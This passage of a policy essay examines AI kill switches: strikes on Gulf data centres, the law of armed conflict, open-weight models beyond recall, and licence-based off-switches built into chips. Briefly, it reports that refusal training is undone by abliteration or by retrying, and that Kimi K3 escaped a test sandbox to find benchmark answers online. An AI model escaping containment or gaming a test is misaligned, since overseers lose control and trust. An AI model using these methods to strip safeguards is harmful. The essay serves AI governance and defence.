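### Iran's strikes on Amazon

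In March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the damaged sites were still mostly offline more than six months later.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate groups of data centres meant to keep one failure from taking down the rest. In Bahrain the strikes damaged several zones and effectively put the whole region out of service. In the Emirates they damaged one of three zones beyond recovery. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS announced in mid-September that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in that zone. *Iranian strikes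 on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses in both countries.

In July, Iranian state-linked media also claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes the claim to the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, which had an obvious interest in exaggerating. AWS's account of the March damage is much better evidence.

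The strikes confirm that a fairly cheap weapon can close a data centre for months. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that AWS told its customers to move to other regions. Customers with copies elsewhere could start again there, so the permanent losses fell on those who had kept everything in one place. A state that expected an attack on its AI would be very unlikely to keep its model weights in only one place, because they fit on a few storage drives.

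The damage also spread well beyond the countries that started the war. Bahrain and the Emirates hosted buildings belonging to Amazon, an American company. The Emirates had spent years persuading Washington to sell it advanced chips, and by September a plan for OpenAI to become the first tenant of a huge new complex in Abu Dhabi appeared to have stalled. Amazon's other customers in the region had no part in the war either, and many probably did not know which building held their data.

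### What the law of armed conflict allows

The United Nations Charter permits a state to use force, including a strike on a data centre, only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A cyberattack that killed many people might count as an armed attack. Theft, fraud and espionage almost certainly do not, however large the losses, so a state that bombed a data centre in response would be breaking the law. The same objection applies to a preventive strike on a rival's AI project. Some governments claim a right to act against an imminent attack, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system next year is far from being one.

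During a war, the law of armed conflict governs what each side may attack. Under the usual test, which comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the United States accepts that the duties to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm bind everyone. In its doctrine, the American military also interprets the test broadly enough to include objects that sustain an enemy's war effort. On that interpretation, a data centre whose hacking income pays for weapons might qualify, though many other states would disagree.

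A data centre can serve an army and a hospital at once. Its military use can make it a lawful target even though the hospital also uses it. The attacker must still call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It must also choose the means that spares civilians most, so if disabling one customer's machines through a cyber operation would be enough, it should not destroy the building. These rules are hard to apply to cloud computing. Commanders may not know which hall holds the military work or whether it has recently moved, and they can't easily foresee which distant clinic or payment system will fail. Lawyers also disagree over whether destroying civilian data counts as damage to a civilian object, which matters to customers who lost all their data in the Gulf.

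Governments also have to accept the same rules for their own data centres. The Pentagon uses commercial AI and cloud services heavily, so an American argument that a foreign company's data centre is a fair target would also apply to data centres in Virginia. Between nuclear powers, a strike on either side's territory could lead to retaliation that neither had planned. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this risk by placing wider hostilities at the top of their escalation ladder, directly above strikes on data centres.

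### Whether the physical option makes a switch unnecessary

In a country with working courts, a ministerial power to close a whole data centre would rarely improve on what police can already do. Once they know which machines a criminal is using, they can ask the owner to turn them off or can seize them under a warrant. The exceptions are urgent cases in which an operator refuses and nobody can find a judge in time. An emergency court procedure like the one for suspending accounts would cover most of these. Both methods depend on police being able to find the machines, which becomes doubtful when anyone can run a downloaded model at a small site.

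The argument does not hold for data centres abroad. A government could destroy a hostile state's data centre, as it could destroy that state's banks or ports, but doing so would be unlawful in response to most misuse and might start a war. The hostile state could also continue with the copies of the AI model it kept elsewhere. A government would want a milder and more precise option for responses between a diplomatic protest and an air strike.

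Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the British new clause 12 provides a way to shut down a data centre whose operators refuse, since both give orders to companies that would probably obey anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches that several states control jointly, which would come closer. Rivals would have to agree to them before a crisis, and the switches would have to work on chips inside a country whose government wanted to keep them running. Disabling chips remotely would avoid an explosion and the deaths of technicians, but a state that had not agreed to it could still regard it as an attack.

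## Models that no provider can switch off

No company can withdraw copies of a model that the public has downloaded, or copies held by thieves or a foreign state. Police can seize a server and an air force can bomb a data centre, but only if they know where the model is running. A provider knows where its own service runs, but nobody has a complete list of the machines running a publicly downloaded model, and thieves or a foreign state would keep the location of their copies secret.

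### Downloaded, stolen and state-run models

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the controls it would have over a hosted model, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also sets out the benefits of publishing open-weight models. Organisations can run a model privately and adapt it to their work, and they can rely on it because no provider can change or discontinue it. Criminals can rely on it for the same reason, and AISI warns that publishing a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

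Open-weight models usually come with some training to refuse harmful requests, but a user who holds the weights can undo it. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it. Often users don't need to change the weights at all. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques beat the safeguards of an open-weight model from Zhipu between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic, which published these results, competes with Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of other open-weight models.

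If someone stole a closed model's weights, its provider could not switch off the stolen copy either. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy 1.4 terabytes, the size of a large model, in a little over three hours. Developers can make this harder by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In the best-known leak, Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in 2023, and about a week later someone posted it on a public forum. A thief who kept the weights private would be harder to detect, since the original file would still be in place.

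Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its open-weight model Kimi K3 on Fable's answers to copy abilities from Fable without its weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this training might explain why K3 is weak at hacking. Fable blocks many cyber requests, so its answers would have taught K3 little about attacks. If the accusation is true, a provider's refusals can limit what a copy learns, even though the provider can't switch the copy off.

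A state can download a model, steal one or train its own. Training is the hardest of these, because most countries have few advanced chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The chip shortage also limits how many agents a state can run at once, but even a poor state can run a few.

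### How much hardware a copy needs

To run at full speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips. At the start of December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of K3, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the two have the same base. That base has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives a format of four bits, or half a byte, for each one:

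2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Forkast gives the same size for K3 and notes that it can run on machines with no outside connection. The file would fit on a portable drive. Running the model takes one modern server or three older ones.

| Hardware | Total chip memory | Left after loading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight 80-gigabyte chips | 640 GB | Too small |
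| Three such servers | 1,920 GB | 520 GB |
| One server with eight 288-gigabyte chips | 2,304 GB | 904 GB |

The model needs some of the remaining memory for the text it is working on. The newest kind of server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a successful extortion gang could afford, and draws about as much power as two home car chargers.

K3 also does much less calculation than its size suggests, because it is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts that uses only a few of them for each piece of text. It uses 104 billion parameters at a time, under 4% of the total. A user could run it without any AI chips by keeping the weights in the ordinary memory of a large server, and get perhaps a few words a second.

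A smaller model with 32 billion parameters takes up only 16 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a single graphics card made for video games.

Running costs are low too. At advertised prices, AISI's longest hacking tests cost about $85 a run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given a harder task, produced a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. The model used security fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users.

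One server is enough for a patient attack on a few targets, and investigators looking for unusual electricity use would never notice it.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common scale of general ability. By 3 December this lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. These figures understate the lead of any company that keeps its strongest model private.

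AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 near the upper end of the July range.

The same lag can hide a large increase in the capability of models that anyone can download. American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. A few months later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's successor had matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed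 the hardest one.

Less than five months after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on these tests, and the department could not recall that model by sending a letter.

### Known use by criminals and states

There is little public evidence of misuse, partly because nobody monitors private copies of these models. Most known cases come from malware that investigators recovered or products that criminals advertised.

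In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. The malware used an open-weight model from Alibaba to write the commands it would run on a victim's computer. It accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could cut the attackers off. But the model, at 32 billion parameters, was small enough that the attackers could have run it on a single graphics card of their own.

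Criminals also sell access to altered models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that one chatbot sold under the name WormGPT ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

A state can put a downloaded model to military use without asking its developer. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek. China would not call this misuse, and DeepSeek may not have objected. If the company had objected, it could not have refused as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, because the model's weights were already public.

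None of these cases required the best model available, and none shows that private copies have yet caused losses on the scale of the Binance theft. The Firefox experiment is mainly evidence of what an attacker could now do.

Open-weight models can also misbehave without any criminal intent. In August 2026, K3 escaped from a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online, much as OpenAI's agents had in July. OpenAI could quarantine the prototype mainly responsible, but Moonshot couldn't do the same with K3 because it had already published the model's weights.

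### What a developer can do before release

A developer can't recall model weights once it has published them, so it has to settle most safety questions beforehand. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own service from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. During those 12 days it could watch how customers used the model and could still have changed or withheld the weights.

Moonshot had also removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping material on general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release. Moonshot tested the effect by comparing the model with a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's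 own test, which required models to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. This could matter in a long attack: if the model had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with one independent try at each, its chance of finishing would fall from about 37% to 12%. But a real attacker can usually try again, and the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. Anyone who wants more hacking ability can use DeepSeek's open model instead.

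The cuts to K3.1 Pro's training data also came too late to remove what K3 had already learned, because K3.1 Pro started from K3. Filtering from the beginning appears to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI and AISI removed material on biological threats from the training data of small models, and the models stayed poor at the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on it. A state with plenty of chips could train for longer, but most criminals would probably look for another model.

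Developers have less reason to withhold model weights if open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. Moonshot argues that these models let more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated. He says that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. His point about hospitals is persuasive, because many lack the staff to use a defensive model even if it is free.

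A government can influence a release only if it has power over the developer, and the Chinese government has that power over the developers of many leading open-weight models. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software vulnerabilities. If officials treated publishing weights as an export, they could block a release that the United States has no legal power to stop.

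### Why Lieu's bill leaves them out

Representative Ted Lieu acknowledges that his AI Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" in a CNBC interview on 6 August 2026, which his office reproduced in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He said that once a company puts such a model on the internet, people take it and change whatever they want, so the government cannot work with the company to fix it. He also argued that the bill was urgent because advanced closed models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. He did not rule out adding open-weight models to an "alert system" later. Such a system could warn officials that a dangerous model was circulating but would not let them stop it.

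Lieu is right about the technical limit. His reasoning also shows that the bill mainly addresses runaway systems at large American companies, since a criminal can avoid the switch by downloading a model.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would go further than the bill. Washington debated one and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting them, which would have inconvenienced the users of a tool like LameHug. But it would also deprive honest companies of cheap models, and a criminal could still run a saved copy.

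### The redundancy objection without a provider

The objection that kill switches are redundant depends mainly on officials being able to call a provider. If the most dangerous users run their own copies of a model, there is no provider to call, and the speed with which Anthropic closes accounts doesn't show that existing controls are enough.

Downloaded models are not a reason to pass the American bill or new clause 12, because both would leave nearly all copies of those models running.

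The lag between closed and open-weight models gives supporters of a switch a better argument. The strongest models still run on their developers' services, so a switch could deny everyone the newest dangerous abilities until open-weight models catch up. Even a few months can be valuable. The selected defenders who got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building attacks. The defenders therefore had about four months, or longer if Barry's estimate of the lag is more accurate.

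But restricted access gave the defenders this advantage by letting them use a model that most attackers did not have. A shutdown takes the model away from defenders as well as attackers. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5. For up to 18 of those days, the June order kept Mythos 5 from the security teams that had been using it, so they lost up to about an eighth of their head start.

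A shutdown would be easier to justify if defenders could do little with the time. Suppose a published jailbreak got a hosted model to give reliable instructions for making a biological weapon, and no open-weight model could match them. Stopping the hosted model would delay the danger for everyone, perhaps by months. AISI's estimates cover only hacking, so the delay in biology could be shorter or longer.

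Even a long delay would not affect what open-weight models can already do. Fraudsters and ordinary hackers rarely need the best model, and the copies they have will keep working. But running a copy requires chips, which users can't download as they can a model, so some proposals would put the off-switch in the chip.

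## How a chip that is off by default would work

To turn off a running chip, somebody has to get a command to it. This is easy in a data centre with a cooperative owner, but a smuggler can put the machines in an unmarked building, disconnect them from the internet and shield them from radio signals. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to such chips, and instead proposes a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when a regular signal to continue fails to arrive. Many trains have a dead man's switch that applies the brakes if the driver collapses and lets go of a pedal.

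For a chip, the signal to continue is a digital licence that expires. A smuggler who blocks every message to the chip also blocks its next licence, so the chip stops when the current one runs out. To keep it running, the smuggler has to ask the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of governments, for a new one.

A chip that is on by default needs a command to shut it down, and that command could be detected or blocked. In a recent student project at Princeton, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a small circuit that disables or slows a graphics chip when it receives a secret command. To hide the command from a system that might intercept it, Forzani encoded it in ordinary-looking sentences that only a running language model could decode. Statistical analysis could still pick out the sentences, and the command would fail, however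 well disguised, if the owner kept the sentences from reaching the chip.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that chips that only report on themselves deter only people who fear what a government will do next, and that those most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to respond to sanctions. The US Congress is negotiating a measure of this kind, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have some means of verifying whether they have gone to a forbidden destination (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), but would not make them stop working there.

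### From a random number to a licence

Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in every AI chip. Each block goes through the same steps:

1. The block generates a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip's owner collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
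4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key built into its circuits. If the licence is genuine and fits the nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip stolen from a warehouse does nothing until somebody gets it a licence. The chip's public key can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who took the chip apart would find nothing that could sign a licence. The nonce prevents the owner from using one licence twice. Even if a million chips renewed their licences twice a day for five years, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

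The large number of blocks protects the chip against physical attack. Each block performs a simple but necessary task, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip. Someone who bypassed one block would still have a chip that failed in thousands of other places. Attackers of computer systems usually need to succeed only once, but an attacker facing Petrie's design has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

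The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would need at most 400 million. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add about 0.5%.

Petrie has published only a design for the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and classed built-in off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

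### The first proposals

Two American research organisations set out the basic idea in 2024. RAND called its version offline licensing, because the chip checks the licence itself without needing a live connection. According to Ansari, a chip under RAND's scheme would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a product that keeps some processor features locked until the customer buys them.

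*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the other proposal, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a single hardened security module on each data centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had a current licence and up-to-date firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. This would also force owners to install security fixes. CNAS noted that many of the parts already exist, for example in iPhones, which block the installation of unauthorised apps. It expected leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years to make the technology secure enough.

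In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a version that manufacturers could deliver sooner, as a firmware update, possibly within a year. Each licence would apply to one specific chip and allow it a set number of clock cycles, the ticks by which a processor times its work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at a typical 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

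The update might have worked even on chips already sold, which the later design cannot be used on, but it would have been easier to defeat by tampering with the hardware. It also required the chip to keep a permanent record of used licences, and Petrie thought existing chips might have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. With 100 entries and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days. Random nonces remove this limit because the chip no longer needs a record.

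### What engineers have built and simulated

The closest thing to working hardware is a gate that checks each job before a chip runs it. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes one built on a small embedded device running a language model. A separate authority approves each job in advance, encrypts it and gives it a number. The gate releases no part of the job until it has checked the approval, and it accepts each approval only once. In tests, it released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated.

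The gate added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. One pass through the language model takes 210 jobs, so the gate delayed each pass by about two thousandths of a second. A commercial data centre runs far larger models on far faster chips, and an authority outside the building could hardly approve every job there. But the experiment shows that a simple circuit can block unapproved work even when the computer's own software is hostile.

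Other engineers have combined the licence with a check on the chip's location. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends requiring new AI chips to prove where they are in order to function. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with a mobile phone radio inside the chip's package. At random times, a verifier sends the chip a challenge through a private 5G mast at an approved site. If the chip answers quickly enough, it gets a short lease to keep running. A late answer suggests that somebody has moved the chip and is relaying its messages over a long cable. In simulation, the system rejected every answer relayed over 300 kilometres or more. If somebody cuts the radio link, the chip stops when its lease runs out.

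Rajaraman and colleagues also compared leases with a permanent lock, which an earlier design had used. The verifier rejects about one honest answer in 1,000 because radio delays vary. If one rejection permanently disabled a chip, an honest chip would have a 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, chance of surviving 1,000 checks. In their simulated data, the permanent lock disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. With leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one check. A false alarm in a dead man's switch is therefore tolerable only if the chip can start again, as it can in Petrie's design.

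| Design | Where the check takes place | What happens without a licence | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | On the chip | Performance falls to 1% | Proposal |
| CNAS, 2024 | One security module | Chip does not operate | Proposal |
| Petrie, 2024 | Firmware | Chip stops computing | Design on paper |
| Petrie, 2025 | Thousands of blocks in the chip | Chip stops computing | Design on paper |
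| Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026 | Circuit beside a built-in radio | Chip stops until it passes a check | Timing simulated |
| El-Hadedy, 2026 | Gate between the main processor and the circuit that runs the model | Job does not start | Working prototype on a small device |

### How long a licence should last

A short licence lets the authoriser stop a chip sooner. It also makes honest users depend more on the authoriser, because the chip stops if no new licence arrives, whether the cause is a refusal or a breakdown.

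Suppose each licence lasts for a time T, and owners renew only when a licence expires. If the authoriser decides at a random moment to refuse a chip its next licence, the chip keeps running until its current one expires, which takes T/2 on average and T at most. Chips in legitimate use also keep running for T/2 on average and T at most if the authoriser breaks down. If renewals are spread evenly over time, a breakdown of length d shorter than T stops a share d/T of all chips, and a longer one stops them all.

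| | 30-day licence | One-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay before a refusal takes effect | 15 days | 12 hours |
| Longest delay | 30 days | 1 day |
| Honest chips stopped by a six-hour breakdown | Under 1% | 25% |
| Honest chips stopped by a three-day breakdown | 10% | All |

The Seoul hacker reached 60 companies in 44 days. An attacker working at that pace on his own licensed chips would have 15 days left on a 30-day licence, on average, and would reach about 20 more companies in that time. With a one-day licence, he would probably reach only one more. Neither licence would have helped much against the thieves who emptied Binance's wallets in under four hours. Licences would have to last only an hour or two to interrupt an attack that fast, and a licensing breakdown of the same length would then stop every chip in the system.

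Owners could guard against a breakdown in the renewal system by renewing early. If they renewed a seven-day licence every day, no chip would stop unless the breakdown lasted at least six days. But refusing to renew an attacker's licence would then take between six and seven days to stop the chip, because attackers could renew early too.

The authoriser can improve on this by varying the length of licences according to the owner. A hospital group in a friendly country could have 30-day licences at little risk, since officials who needed to stop its machines could phone the group. An owner with no track record, or one in a country where chips often disappear, could get one-day licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using licences in this way for exports to places with a high risk of theft or illegal resale.

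Petrie suggests licences that last several days, with emergency renewal routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage drives. A data centre without an internet connection could use couriers all the time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows for people rather than networks to handle renewals. Some owners of secret or sensitive systems might still object, because the chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data for each renewal, and they would have to trust that nothing else was hidden in it.

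These calculations treat a licence as a period of time, but in both of Petrie's designs it is an amount of computing. A chip that works half the time uses up its allowance half as fast, so a refusal takes twice as long to stop it. Switching the chip off resets the allowance to zero, so the owner cannot save it for later. This is also a problem for honest users, because if a data centre lost power while the authoriser was out of action, its chips would not restart, even if they had weeks of allowance left before the outage.

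Under the 2024 design, an owner could also hoard unused licences in case the authoriser later refused to issue more. Petrie proposed that the authoriser should issue new licences only after receiving proof that the chip had used its old ones. In the 2025 design, each licence works only with the nonce the authoriser signed it for. This makes hoarding harder, but the authoriser still has to limit how much allowance it grants in advance.

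Short licences would be less risky if expiry were gentler. RAND's scheme cuts a chip to 1% of normal performance. At that speed, one to four hours of work by an AI hacking agent would take between four and 17 days, and a hospital's diagnostic system would be almost as useless. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) object that shutting down a whole chip disrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They looked for ways to slow a chip by degrees instead, mainly by restricting its access to its own fast memory.

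In a simulation of an Nvidia chip, the strongest single measures cut the speed of some AI calculations by up to 80%. A system that normally answers in two seconds would take ten. A hospital could probably tolerate that for a few days, but a patient attacker could too. An authoriser might therefore slow chips for the first few days after a licence expires and stop them only later. This would protect honest owners from short breakdowns, but it would also let misusers keep running their chips at reduced speed during those days.

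### Tampering

The owner of a chip has physical access to it and can take as long as necessary to attack it. Petrie's main defence is that an attacker would need to make thousands of precise alterations to each chip, on circuits with features too small for most editing tools, and then repeat the work on the next one. Manufacturers could also use several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one would not unlock the rest.

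Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, mainly by a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. This goal suits a world in which the danger comes from training new models. But a single server with eight modern chips can run the strongest open-weight model, so someone who wanted to misuse an existing model would have to unlock only eight. A criminal gang would still find it easier to buy an older chip with no lock. A hostile state with good laboratories might well decide that unlocking eight chips is worth the effort. Petrie treats such a state as a harder opponent, which may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

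None of the recent experiments tests this defence. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks, Rajaraman and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the chip's package, and Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the throttling circuits. The experiments show that the logic of a licence or a throttle can work, which was the easier part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that versions that can resist a determined adversary may be difficult to design.

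CNAS would start with a lower standard, a tamper-evident chip, which permanently shows signs of interference but does not prevent it. That may be enough if inspectors visit from time to time. Ansari also prefers this standard and compares it to the international inspection of nuclear material. It would work for a company in a friendly country, but North Korea would not let the inspectors in, so only a chip that resists tampering would be useful there.

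An attacker might also tamper with the chip before it is sold, by altering the design or bribing someone at the factory. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to check them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods and finds that no single method gives enough protection, so manufacturers would need to use several at once.

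Some supporters accept that determined attackers will get through. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such locks to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and want to keep export controls alongside them. That is a reasonable aim for a policy against smuggling, but it is less reassuring for misuse by a state, where a few unlocked servers could be enough.

### The signing key

Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences, making the lock worthless on every chip that accepted that key. Petrie's 2025 design builds the public key into the circuits so that an attacker cannot replace it, but this also means the authoriser could not replace it after a theft. In the firmware version, a software update could change the key, but the manufacturer's key for signing updates would then be just as valuable to a thief.

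Both papers recommend dividing the power to sign. If three organisations each held a key and a chip required signatures from any two, a thief would have to steal two keys, and the system would keep working if one organisation went offline. Requiring all three signatures would make theft harder still, but any one organisation could then stop every chip by losing its key or refusing to cooperate. Different batches of chips could also use different keys, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

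The choice of key-holders has political consequences too. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents with licensed computing budgets, states that whoever holds the signing key that the hardware trusts has the authority.

### A new target

A criminal or a hostile state might destroy the keys or knock out the authoriser's service to stop chips everywhere. A kill switch for hosted models raises a similar worry, that somebody could forge the shutdown command. An attacker can trigger a dead man's switch without forging anything, by preventing renewals.

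Petrie proposes ordinary precautions against this: several encrypted copies of the keys in different places, specialised hardware to guard them, and licences long enough to allow time for repairs. Losing the authoriser would stop chips gradually over the length of a licence, whereas a forged shutdown command could stop a model at once. Officials would have a few days before a tenth of the chips stopped if licences lasted 30 days, but less than three hours if they lasted one day.

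The copies would not help against a design fault in the blocks themselves. Such a fault could lock out honest owners even while the authoriser was working. Petrie expects manufacturers to catch these faults with the methods they use for other parts of a chip. Those methods catch most faults, but one found after a million chips had left the factory would be permanent in those chips.

### What a licensed chip is computing

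A basic licence allows a chip to compute without revealing what it computes, so the authoriser cannot tell an honest company's chip from one that a fraudster bought under a false name until somebody complains.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, a "guarantee processor" that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor everything going in and out. It could enforce rules about the chip's work and encrypt its reports to keep the owner's data private. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure and that nobody yet knows how much the design would slow the chip.

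Petrie suggests that future licences could cover only particular model weights or approved kinds of work. Such a rule could prevent some misuse, because a criminal who edits an open-weight model to remove its refusals changes its weights, and the chip could then reject it as unapproved. But the rule would also block researchers and companies that adapt models for legitimate purposes, unless they had each new version approved. It also would not stop a user from using prompts to get harmful help from an approved model.

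Even a chip that could inspect all its work would often fail to recognise misuse. El-Hadedy's gate fixes where in memory a job reads its data but does not check the data itself. A guarantee processor could check more, but misuse can look like normal business, as it did when the Russian procurement manager used Claude to evade trade controls. In *Resourced Authority*, the hardware therefore enforces a budget and an expiry date, and people decide at each renewal whether the system has done damage.

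Supporters can reply that a licence does not need to detect misuse if something else does. This is convincing for stolen or smuggled chips, because the rightful owner or the manufacturer can report the serial numbers. The authoriser can then refuse to renew the chips' licences without knowing where the chips are or what they are being used for. The reply is less convincing when investigators have only the network address of an attack, because they would still have to find out which chip was behind it.

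This control is even weaker for rented machines. The cloud company would hold the licence, so refusing to renew it would stop every customer who shared those chips, perhaps days later. If called, the company could cut off only the customer misusing the chips, within minutes.

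## Who would issue permits, and the objections to a permit regime

A chip that needs a licence prevents misuse only if somebody refuses licences to the right people. The case for giving anyone that power rests on an argument about the misusers whom providers, police and courts cannot stop:

1. People who misuse AI on a serious scale will not stop when someone asks them to.
2. Some of them run their own copy of a model, so no provider can cut them off.
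3. An order to stop works only on people whom the authorities can find and compel.
4. To prevent the harm, a government must therefore make the use of powerful AI depend on permission granted in advance.

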